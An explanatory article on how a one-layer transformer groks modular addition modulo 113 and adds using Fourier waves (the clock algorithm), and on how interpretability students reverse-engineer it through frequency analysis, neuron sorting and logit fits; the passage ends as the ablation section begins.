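# Grokked Modular Addition Networks as Exercises in Reverse Engineering

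## What is a grokked modular addition network?

A grokked modular addition network is a small neural network that has learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. It first memorised its training examples while getting nearly all other sums wrong. Thousands of training steps later, under unchanged conditions, it began to give correct answers to sums that were not in its training data. This late jump is called grokking. The network has no practical use, since a line of code does the same job. People study it for its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have worked out from the weights how the network adds, and repeating their work has become a regular exercise in courses on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

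### Addition on a clock face

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) uses a clock as an everyday example of modular addition. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The divisor is called the modulus, written p. The network that most courses use has p = 113, a prime number. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

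The network receives each number as a token, an arbitrary symbol encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that symbol. The encoding does not indicate that 8 follows 7, or that 112 and 0 are adjacent modulo 113. Each input is a sequence of three tokens, a, b and "=", and the network has to choose one of 113 possible answers at the position of the "=". If the right answer is 37, then 38 is as wrong as 90. The task is like filling in the blanks in a large, partly completed table of symbols without knowing that the symbols are numbers.

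### Inside a one-layer transformer

Today's language models are transformers with dozens of layers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a transformer with a single layer, and that version has become the standard.

The network processes a question in four stages. The first is the embedding, a lookup table that replaces each token with a learned list of 128 numbers. The network then adds another learned list to mark the token's position in the sequence. At this point the list at the "=" position is the same for every question, so it contains no information about a or b.

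Attention brings in that information and is the only part of the network that moves anything between positions. The layer has four attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head scores every position and converts the scores into fractions that add up to 1. It then applies its own weights to the list at each position, averages the results using those fractions, and adds the average to the list at "=". That list now depends on both inputs.

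The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer comes next and has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, called its preactivation, and applies ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero. The layer then adds weighted sums of the neurons' outputs to the list at "=". A final table of weights, the unembedding, turns that list into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

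ReLU matters because a network that only added a contribution from a to a contribution from b could not do the task. If every logit were such a sum, the logits of the correct answers, totaled over all 12,769 pairs, would equal the total for the answers that are one too high, because both totals would contain every contribution from every input to every answer exactly once. The correct answers therefore could not always win. Both ReLU and the attention shares, which vary with a and b, break this additive structure. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), an introductory blog post, recommends toy problems like this one that need both attention and non-linear processing, arguing that purely linear tasks are too easy to call for a transformer.

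Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales the numbers between stages and makes the weights harder to interpret. Their network has about 227,000 weights.

### Training it

Before training, the network's weights are random, and so are its answers. Training measures the network's error with a loss, in this case cross-entropy. The network's logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss on one question is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Spreading the probability evenly over the 113 possible answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and certainty in the correct answer gives zero. At each step, an optimiser, a program called AdamW, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

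Nanda and colleagues randomly chose 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830 sums, for training and kept the other 8,900 or so as a test set. The test pairs never influence the weights, so they show whether the network has found a rule that generalises, meaning it works on new cases, or has overfitted, meaning it has learned only its training examples. Overfitting is easy because the network has sixty weights for every training example. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network processes all the training pairs at once, so each epoch updates the weights once.

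Weight decay is also important. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, regardless of the loss. The standard setup uses a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, which scales each step. AdamW multiplies the two, so each update shrinks every weight by a thousandth. A weight that does nothing to reduce the loss therefore halves in about 700 epochs, and a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps restoring it.

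### The late jump

Test performance usually roughly follows training performance. If a network has fitted its training examples but still performs at chance on the test set, most practitioners would stop and change something. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) let such runs continue. They trained a two-layer transformer on tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half of the table used for training, the network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half of the table became close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

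In the standard addition setup, the delay is shorter but the pattern is the same. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts. In each one, training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, while test accuracy stayed low until it climbed to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 epochs. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published repetition of the run with all its records, training accuracy passed 99 percent at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90 percent at epoch 10,017. Loss is more informative than accuracy because it still varies when every answer is already right. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a learner's account of the exercise, plots the loss for a run of the same kind. The training loss drops below one millionth in just over 1,000 epochs. The test loss stays flat or rises slightly, starts to fall shortly before epoch 10,000, and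 reaches one millionth at around 14,000.

Grokking depends on settings such as the amount of training data and the weight decay. Power and colleagues found that, for a table of permutations with a quarter to a third of the entries visible, a network took 40 to 50 percent longer to generalise when one percent of the training data was removed. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, training and test loss fell together. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task and report that with too little weight decay a network only memorises, with more it groks, with still more it generalises straight away, and with too much it learns nothing.

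It is less clear whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, the general term for training rules that discourage overfitting. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example, which they produced to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay is therefore the reliable way to produce grokking, but probably not the only one. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic-like tasks.

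### Waves over the numbers 0 to p − 1

Power and colleagues found a hint of what such networks learn when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and the numbers lay around a circle. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, later built the simplified one-layer setup and noticed that its internal quantities rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. The network adds using sines and cosines, which can be seen with a Fourier transform.

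The Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. For example, suppose the modulus is 4 and a quantity has the values 5, 4, 1, 2 for the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3. This list equals three times a constant (1, 1, 1, 1), plus twice a cosine wave that completes one cycle in four steps (1, 0, −1, 0), plus the matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1).

The amount of a wave in a list is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the sum of the wave's squared entries. For the cosine, this is (5 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0) / 2 = 2. The fourth wave for this modulus is (1, −1, 1, −1). Its sum of products with the example list is 5 − 4 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the list contains none of it.

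For p = 113, the available waves are a constant and, for each whole number k from 1 to 56, the pair cos(w_k x) and sin(w_k x), where w_k = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes as x goes from 0 to 113. Because k is a whole number, each wave returns to its starting value when the numbers wrap around, as the clock does. This gives 113 waves for 113 values, and the rewriting loses no information. Higher frequencies repeat the same waves, because 113 − k gives the same cosine as k and the same sine with its sign reversed.

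Most quantities inside the network depend on both inputs, so their values form a 113 × 113 grid. The Fourier transform then runs along both rows and columns, expressing the grid as a weighted sum of products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b).

The transform is useful because it shows how many waves are needed to make up a list. A list of arbitrary values, as one would expect from memorised answers, needs nearly all of them. If a quantity inside the network needs only a handful, that is unlikely to be an accident, and it suggests that the network's method is related to those waves.

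### Reverse engineering, and why this case

The open question was how the trained network adds modulo 113, which its correct answers alone cannot show. A stored table of all 12,769 results, a procedure that adds and then subtracts 113 when necessary, and a procedure that turns a dial would all give the same outputs. Reverse engineering the network means working out from its weights and internal values which procedure it follows, step by step, and then testing the finding, for instance by removing the parts that supposedly matter and checking that the answers fail. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares this with working backwards from a compiled program, which machines can run but people cannot easily read. The comparison assumes what Nanda calls the core hypothesis of the field, that networks learn algorithms a person could understand, though nothing in training pushes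 them to make those algorithms clear.

Modular addition suits a first attempt at reverse engineering because the network can be tested on every input and trained quickly. A student can run all 12,769 questions at once, as Balcells does, record every internal value, and view the complete behaviour of any neuron as a 113-by-113 grid. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so claims about how it works always rest on a sample. The 575-lab training run took about 21 minutes on a single L4, a modest data-centre graphics processor, and would take about three hours on an ordinary graphics processor. Pearce and colleagues call the task "the fruit fly of grokking", meaning that the networks are small enough to map completely and quick to produce in thousands.

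Researchers still use it for the same reasons. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani) trained such networks up to three times faster by penalising embeddings that use many waves, which bypasses grokking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, grokking is the controlled setting where researchers have most fully shown how to follow a hidden mechanism as it forms.

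The algorithm the network learned also makes the case a good exercise. It is exact enough to write as a formula and compare with the network number by number, but few people would guess it, because it uses trigonometry, which no schoolbook method of adding does. In a self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post where the work first appeared, Nanda says its main achievement was proving that one can recover a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also concedes that a small model and a clean task made the job unusually easy, and that the investigators did not fully understand some details of even this model.

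## How can a network add with sines and cosines?

To add a and b on a clock face, you turn the hand by a positions and then by b more. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues attribute to their network performs these turns using coordinates. They called it Fourier multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the clock algorithm, after the way people add hours.

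For a single frequency k, write w = 2πk/p. The algorithm then runs as follows.

| Step | What the network computes | Part credited with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb | Embedding |
| 2 | cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b) | Attention and MLP layers |
| 3 | cos w(a + b − c) for every candidate answer c | Output weights of the MLP, combined with the unembedding |
| 4 | The sum of these scores over several frequencies | The same output weights |

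### Placing the numbers on a circle

The pair (cos wn, sin wn) gives the coordinates of a point at angle wn on a circle of radius 1. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 lie around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 2, each step from n to n + 1 covers two of the p positions, so the numbers go around twice before returning to 0. When p is prime, every frequency gives each number its own position. With other moduli, numbers can share a position, as the hours 1 and 7 do on a twelve-hour dial with k = 2.

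Trigonometry is an easy step for the network because it can look up cosines instead of calculating them. Training can fill the embedding's lookup table with any 113 values, including those of a cosine wave. As Nanda explains in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a wave over all real numbers would be harder, but here the network needs the wave's values only at the whole numbers from 0 to 112.

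### Adding the angles

The network now has the points at angles wa and wb, and it has to compute the point at angle wa + wb. We can derive the formula for this from what a rotation does. Adding the coordinates of the two points does not give the right point.

Call the two angles A and B. Turning the plane by B moves the point (1, 0) to (cos B, sin B). It moves (0, 1), which is a quarter turn further on, to (−sin B, cos B). The point at angle A is a mixture of those two starting points, namely cos A times (1, 0) plus sin A times (0, 1). A rotation preserves such mixtures, so it sends the point at angle A to

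cos A × (cos B, sin B) + sin A × (−sin B, cos B).

That point must also lie at angle A + B, where the coordinates are cos(A + B) and sin(A + B). Matching the coordinates, with A = wa and B = wb, gives the two angle-sum identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) describe the same step as multiplying two rotation matrices, which are two-by-two tables of sines and cosines that each encode a turn. Multiplying them requires the four products on the right of the identities.

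The network never has to check whether a + b has passed p, because its waves repeat every p numbers.

### Scoring the candidate answers

The network still has to turn a point on a circle into 113 logits. It does this by comparing the point with the position of every possible answer c. The cosine of the angle between them measures how close they are: it equals 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite. To get this cosine, put −wc in place of the second angle in the first identity. Reversing an angle leaves its cosine alone and flips the sign of its sine, so

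cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

This also contains products, but one factor in each, cos wc or sin wc, is fixed for a given answer c, so the network can store it as a weight. Each logit is then a weighted sum of two quantities that the network already has, which is the only kind of operation the output weights can perform.

The score reaches 1 only if w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, so p must divide k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, p must divide a + b − c. The only candidate from 0 to p − 1 that satisfies this is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. One frequency is therefore enough to always give the right answer the highest score.

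### A worked example modulo 7

If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the answer should be 9 mod 7 = 2. With k = 1, each step of 1 is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees.

The embedding supplies the points (−0.2225, −0.9749) for 5 and (−0.9010, −0.4339) for 4. The identities combine them:

cos w(a + b) = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225

sin w(a + b) = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749

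This is the position of the number 2, at about 102.9 degrees. The two original angles, 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees plus one full turn. The score for c = 2 is (−0.2225)² + (0.9749)² = 1. For c = 3, whose point is (−0.9010, 0.4339), it is (−0.2225)(−0.9010) + (0.9749)(0.4339) = 0.62. The table gives all seven scores for this calculation and for the same calculation at k = 2.

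| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3, the neighbours of the right answer, 2. With k = 2, those neighbours are further round the circle from 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6, which scored lowest at k = 1. Adding the rows therefore raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the highest wrong score to 0.40. The lead more than quadruples, from 0.38 to 1.60, although the number of waves only doubles.

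### Why 113 needs several frequencies

With 113 points on a circle instead of seven, adjacent points are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is about 0.9985. With one frequency, the right answer therefore scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.9985, a difference of about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency does not help, because it only changes which numbers are adjacent.

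A network with a single cosine wave would get every sum right but still have a high loss. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers is e raised to the difference between their logits. The right answer's logit would exceed its nearest rival's by only about 0.0015, so the right answer would be barely more probable. To make it a thousand times as probable, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 4,500. That takes large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking. Pearce and colleagues say networks combine frequencies because several waves together lower the loss without larger weights.

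Nanda and colleagues call the frequencies that matter in their main network its key frequencies, and these are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their appendix shows why using several frequencies helps, with the example of an answer that is wrong by 8. At frequency 14, moving 8 numbers along covers 14 × 8 = 112 positions, one short of a full turn, so the wrong answer sits next to the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same move covers 280 positions, which is two full turns plus 54 positions, or nearly another half turn. The wrong answer is then almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. Two frequencies together can therefore rule out wrong answers that either one alone would score almost as highly as the right answer.

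With these two frequencies, a wrong answer at a distance of 16 still has a sum of 1.96, against 2 for the right answer, because both waves are close to their peaks there. The other frequencies reduce this sum. The next table shows the result when all five waves have equal weight. Its figures come from the formula, not from measurements of the trained network, which weights its waves somewhat unequally. The totals use unrounded values.

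| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **5.00** |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

(For frequency 52 at distance 16, Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, but the formula gives −0.65.)

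The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one, in either direction around the circle, and score 2.59. The right answer now leads by 2.41, over 1,500 times its lead with a single wave. Multiplying each wave by only about 2.9 makes the right answer a thousand times as probable as either of these wrong ones. The waves all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, which physicists call constructive interference. An answer that is off by 1 scores −1.97, far below one that is off by 16, so being numerically closer to the right answer does not give a wrong answer a higher score.

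If the network used every available frequency, no wrong answer would score close to the right one. For any wrong answer, the angles at frequencies 0, 1, 2 and so on up to p − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the rest add up to −1. Frequencies k and p − k have equal cosines, so counting only one from each pair gives −0.5. At p = 113 there are 56 such pairs, so the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer −0.5.

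Some networks use the full set of frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on the complete addition table for p = 23, and it used all 11. Transformers trained like Nanda and colleagues' use only three to eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary and changes with the random starting weights.

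### Why multiplication is the hard step

Every step of the algorithm except step 2 only looks up stored values or forms weighted sums, which networks do naturally. Step 2 needs products such as cos wa cos wb. A weighted sum can't compute these because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, and here both factors change from question to question.

ReLU does not multiply either. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output of a ReLU layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. Plotted against two inputs, the output is a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, while the surface of a product is curved everywhere.

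A unit that squared its input would solve the problem at once, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

Two such units give the exact product of any two numbers. ReLU can produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the obvious substitute for the formula is (|x + y| − |x − y|) / 2. This uses four ReLU neurons and is exact if x and y are each −1, 0 or 1. But for x = y = 0.5 it gives 0.5, while the product is 0.25. Cosines take many values between −1 and 1, so the substitute only roughly approximates their product.

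ReLU neurons approximate the curve of a square with straight segments, and adding neurons makes the segments shorter. Within a single layer, halving the length of the segments cuts the largest error to a quarter. Adding layers is more efficient. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) proves that if layers can be added, a ReLU network can multiply with a size that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. But the standard addition network has just one MLP layer. The need for many neurons comes from ReLU's straight segments. According to *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), four neurons can multiply as accurately as one likes if their nonlinear function is smooth and curves at the point where they operate.

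A network would not need the products if its neurons output the sine of their weighted sum, like those Huang and Li (2025) studied in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. Such a neuron can add wa and wb first and then take the sine, which gives sin w(a + b) directly. A second neuron, shifted by a quarter turn, gives the cosine. Huang and Li prove that two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of inputs exactly, for any modulus. A network with a trigonometric lookup table and ReLU neurons needs multiplication because it takes the sines and cosines before adding.

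Attention really does multiply two changing quantities, because a head's fractions and the information they weight both depend on the inputs. Suppose a head gives the fraction ½ + g(cos wa − cos wb) to the first number and the rest to the second, where g is a constant, and that it carries over sin wa from the first and sin wb from the second. Its output is then

½(sin wa + sin wb) + g(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

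Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −(sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb), which is −sin w(a + b), plus terms that involve only a or only b. The head has produced one of the two required quantities, but later weights must cancel the extra terms. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the attention fractions come close to this form, apart from a shift of the wave. They report that two of the four heads form products and the other two amplify the waves from the embedding.

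Nanda says that attention is the obvious place to multiply, and that he was very surprised the network also uses ReLU to do so. ReLU can contribute because its bend makes it act roughly like squaring, and the square of cos wa + cos wb contains the term 2 cos wa cos wb. In Nanda's example, ReLU(0.5 + cos wa + cos wb) is approximately 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa cos wb. A single neuron's approximation is inaccurate, but the errors can cancel across many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the neurons' waves are shifted by random amounts, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

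An experiment by He and colleagues supports the comparison with squaring. In their trained network without attention, they replaced ReLU with other functions and left the weights unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the square or the absolute value, which give the same output for x and −x. It fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with the unchanged input or its cube, which do not. Zhong and colleagues, however, say that the clock algorithm needs true multiplication, which attention can supply, and that a network without that ability may learn a different procedure that needs only absolute values.

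## What do students do in the exercise, and what should they find?

Students take a network that has already grokked and work out from its weights and activations that it adds using sine and cosine waves. Most versions of the exercise use the one-layer transformer with p = 113, so students can compare their plots and numbers with those that Nanda and colleagues published. The versions differ mainly in how much of the answer they reveal in advance.

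### The teaching versions

The best-known version is section 1.5.2 of ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety. Students download the trained weights and write much of the analysis code in a notebook that explains each step. The parts on the finished network are titled "Periodicity & Fourier basis" and "Circuit and Feature Analysis". Students can tell from these titles that the Fourier transform is the right tool, which the original investigators had to discover. They still have to implement it, read the plots and decide what each one supports. Balcells, who did the exercise with a partner after most of the rest of the course, found it a step up in difficulty. The last part, "Analysis During Training", uses snapshots of the network saved every 100 epochs, and most of its code is provided.

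ARENA moved its exercises to a new website in early 2026. According to *New ARENA material*, the site has a study planner and a built-in language model that students can question about the exercises. ARENA used to advise students to write their code without an AI assistant, but *New ARENA material* leans towards recommending that more people use one to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. In section 1.5.2, this shifts students' work from programming the Fourier transforms to interpreting them.

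Nanda and colleagues' annotated notebook contains the code for their results and instructions for downloading the saved networks. Because it includes the solution, it is better suited to readers who want to check or alter the analysis than to students who want to work it out themselves.

The interactive article by Pearce and colleagues, from Google's PAIR research group, requires no programming. Its network (p = 67) has 24 neurons and no attention, so it may not add in the same way as the transformer. Readers move the mouse along the loss curve and watch the weights change from noise into regular waves. Pearce and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with only five neurons and 20 weights, on a fixed embedding that places the numbers on a circle. This network gets every sum right, and its weights are easy to read. The neurons' input weights point in evenly spaced directions around a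 circle, forming a star, and their output weights go round the circle twice as fast. Readers can then look for the same pattern in the 24-neuron network, where a Fourier transform shows the star-shaped arrangement at each of the network's four frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26).

An unofficial twelve-week course, arena-in-12-weeks, builds on ARENA's notebooks. Modular addition was the final week's project in an earlier version (*Capstone*). The modular addition network is now one of three small networks that students compare in week six (*Understanding models trained on small tasks*). For each network, they write down the target behaviour, the proposed mechanism, the measurement that supports it, an intervention or control, and the limits of the evidence.

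Other people have released trained networks with little or no teaching material, so students must do the whole analysis themselves. 575-lab offers 400 snapshots of a network with p = 113 and 200 of one with p = 53, along with a browser demonstration. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* is a retrained copy of the standard network. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers problems without a published answer, and most months it supplies the weights of a new small network with a starter notebook. In one puzzle, solvers have to find out how the network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

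Students can also train the network themselves, but the result depends on the share of pairs used for training and on the weight decay. In Nanda and colleagues' runs with p = 113, networks trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs grokked. Those trained on 60 percent or more generalised at once, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With p = 53 and 30 percent of the pairs, networks never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. 575-lab's network for p = 53 trained on half of the pairs and passed 90 percent test accuracy at epoch 1,637.

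### Plotting every sum

Students begin by recording every internal value for all 12,769 questions. Those using ARENA's notebook do this with TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers.

An obvious first plot shows each head's average attention to each of the three tokens. It looks uninformative because, at the "=" position, every head splits its attention about equally between a and b and gives almost none to "=" itself (0.1 to 0.4 percent in Nanda and colleagues' measurements).

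Students see the pattern when they stop averaging and rearrange the values of one attention fraction, or of one neuron, into a grid over a and b. Balcells describes this rearrangement as the most interesting conceptual leap in the exercise and says it is hard to absorb. On the grid, head 0's attention to a rises and falls in regular waves with frequency 35. Neuron 0's activation does the same with frequency 42, and the other heads and neurons show similar patterns.

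Students need a similar change of view for the embedding, which represents each input as a list of 128 numbers. They pick one position in the list and plot its value across the inputs, which have a natural order from 0 to 112, and they see a wave. Balcells had expected to look at all 128 numbers for a single input, such as 5, but their order is arbitrary, so a plot of them has no recognisable shape.

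Students can turn their visual impression of the attention heads into an equation. Because the "=" token is always the same, the score a head gives to a number depends only on that number. Each head's scores therefore form a lookup table with 113 entries, and the fraction of attention that goes to a depends on the entry for a minus the entry for b. Nanda and colleagues fitted a single wave to each of the four heads' tables. The waves have frequencies 35, 42, 52 and 42, and each explains between 92 and 99 percent of the variance in its table.

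Nanda and colleagues call this periodicity suggestive evidence, which is reasonable because attention, neurons and logits all get their information about a and b from the embedding. If the embedding repeats at regular intervals, whatever the network computes from it will tend to repeat too. Striped plots from these four parts of the network are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

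The task itself also produces stripes. The pairs whose answer is 37 add up to 37 or 150, so they lie along two diagonal lines in the grid. Any network that gets every sum right must raise the logit for 37 along those lines, even if it has only memorized the table of answers. Students can use a Fourier transform to distinguish memorizing the answers from adding with a few waves. A grid with 1 for every pair whose answer is 37 and 0 elsewhere contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. A network that adds with a few waves would show only a few frequencies, so students learn more from counting them than from seeing stripes.

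### Counting the frequencies in the embedding

To count the frequencies the network uses, students take the Fourier transform of each of the embedding's 128 dimensions across the 113 inputs. For each frequency, they then square the sine and cosine coefficients, add the squares over all 128 dimensions and take the square root. They combine sine and cosine because a wave's starting point is arbitrary, and shifting the wave changes the two coefficients but not the sum of their squares.

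Nanda and colleagues found substantial amounts of only six of the 56 frequencies. Five of these are the key frequencies, which are also significant later in the network.

Students who analyse a different network should expect different numbers. Nanda and colleagues' other four networks differed from the main one only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices at the start. The key frequencies were as follows:

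| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

A student whose own network has peaks at 9 and 31 has therefore made no mistake.

This step supports the claim that the network stores each number as a position on a few circles, but it does not show that the network uses those positions to add. For example, the sixth frequency in the main network is clearly present in the embedding, but later parts hardly use it. Pearce and colleagues give a stronger example. They trained a small network without weight decay that began to generalise and then went back to memorising, yet its embedding was still periodic.

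### Sorting the neurons

The embedding contains sines and cosines of each input separately, but the angle-sum identities require products such as cos wa cos wb. Students look for these products in the 512 MLP neurons by applying the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each neuron's grid of activations.

Each frequency w has eight waves. Four depend on only one input (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the other four are the products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For each frequency, students add up the neuron's squared coefficients on these eight waves, then assign the neuron to the frequency with the largest total. Dividing that total by the sum for all waves except the constant gives the fraction of the neuron's variance that the frequency explains.

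In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 percent). This could not plausibly happen by chance, because a single frequency uses only eight of the 12,768 available waves, and eight waves would explain about 0.06 percent of the variance in a grid of random values on average. Balcells' code leaves products of two different frequencies out of the total, which could make the fits look better than they are, but it also gives 433 neurons above the threshold. Each of these neurons belongs to one of the five key frequencies.

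The remaining 79 neurons respond to the same frequencies less cleanly, and in Balcells' plot they are active for nearly every input. ReLU is therefore almost linear for these neurons, so they can pass on products that attention has formed but cannot form new ones.

Students should then check where each group of neurons sends its output. Nanda and colleagues show that, for the 44 neurons at frequency 14, the weights to the logits, as a function of the candidate answer c, consist almost entirely of cos wc and sin wc at that same frequency. The other groups behave the same way at their own frequencies. Unlike periodicity alone, this supports the claim that the network runs five nearly separate calculations, each in its own group of neurons, and combines them only when it adds up the logits.

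The neurons contain the products, but they also contain many waves in a or b alone, which the clock algorithm does not use. The logits contain no significant amount of these single-input waves. Only 20 waves in the two-dimensional transform of the logits are large, and they are the four products at each of the five key frequencies. The output weights must therefore cancel the single-input waves.

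### Multiplying the output matrices

No nonlinear function comes between the MLP's output weights and the unembedding, so students can multiply the two matrices into one, called the neuron-to-logit map. Each entry is how much one neuron adds to the logit of one answer.

The map leaves out a second route to the logits, in which the output of attention reaches the unembedding without passing through the neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that this route matters little. When they set its contribution to zero, accuracy did not change, and the loss remained extremely small, rising from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷.

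Students then Fourier-transform the map along the 113 answers. They should find that it needs only about ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, whereas a general map of this size would need all 113. When students rebuild the map from these waves alone, the error is less than 0.55 percent of the map, with both measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. This is the closest match between the theory and the network in the analysis, and it confirms that the output weights store cos wc and sin wc, which the clock algorithm needs to score the candidates.

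Each of the ten waves has a list of 512 weights, one per neuron, called a direction. The activity along a direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. If the network uses the algorithm, the activity along the direction that multiplies cos wc should be a multiple of cos w(a + b), and the activity along the direction that multiplies sin wc should be a multiple of sin w(a + b).

For the cosine direction at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

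44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb.

The opposite signs and nearly equal sizes match the identity for cos w(a + b). Rewriting the products gives 44.1 cos w(a + b) + 0.5 cos w(a − b), so the small mismatch in size adds an unwanted wave in a − b that is about ninety times smaller than the wanted wave in a + b. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explains between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance.

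This result is more convincing than the neuron plots because two separate sources of evidence agree. The ten directions come from the output weights alone, while the activity along them is measured by running the network on every input. The procedure doesn't force that activity to depend on a + b, but it does at all five frequencies.

The last comparison concerns the logits, 113 for each of the 12,769 questions, or about 1.44 million in all. Nanda and colleagues approximated them with the clock algorithm's sum of five waves in a + b − c, adjusting only the heights of the waves to get the closest fit. The formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

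Students should distinguish the 95 percent figure, which is evidence about how a trained network adds, from an easier check of the formula itself. *Understanding models trained on small tasks* includes a few lines of code that apply the five-wave formula, with equal heights, to 100 + 50. The formula gives the highest score to 37, which shows that it can add, whether or not any network uses it.

### Testing by ablation

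The comparisons so far show that the network closely matches a formula, but the waves could still be a by-product of training. The formula leaves five percent of the variance in the logits unexplained, and that remainder could in principle contain a memorised table that produces the answers. Students test this directly with ablation, in which they change one part of the computation, leave the rest as it was, and see what happens to the answers.

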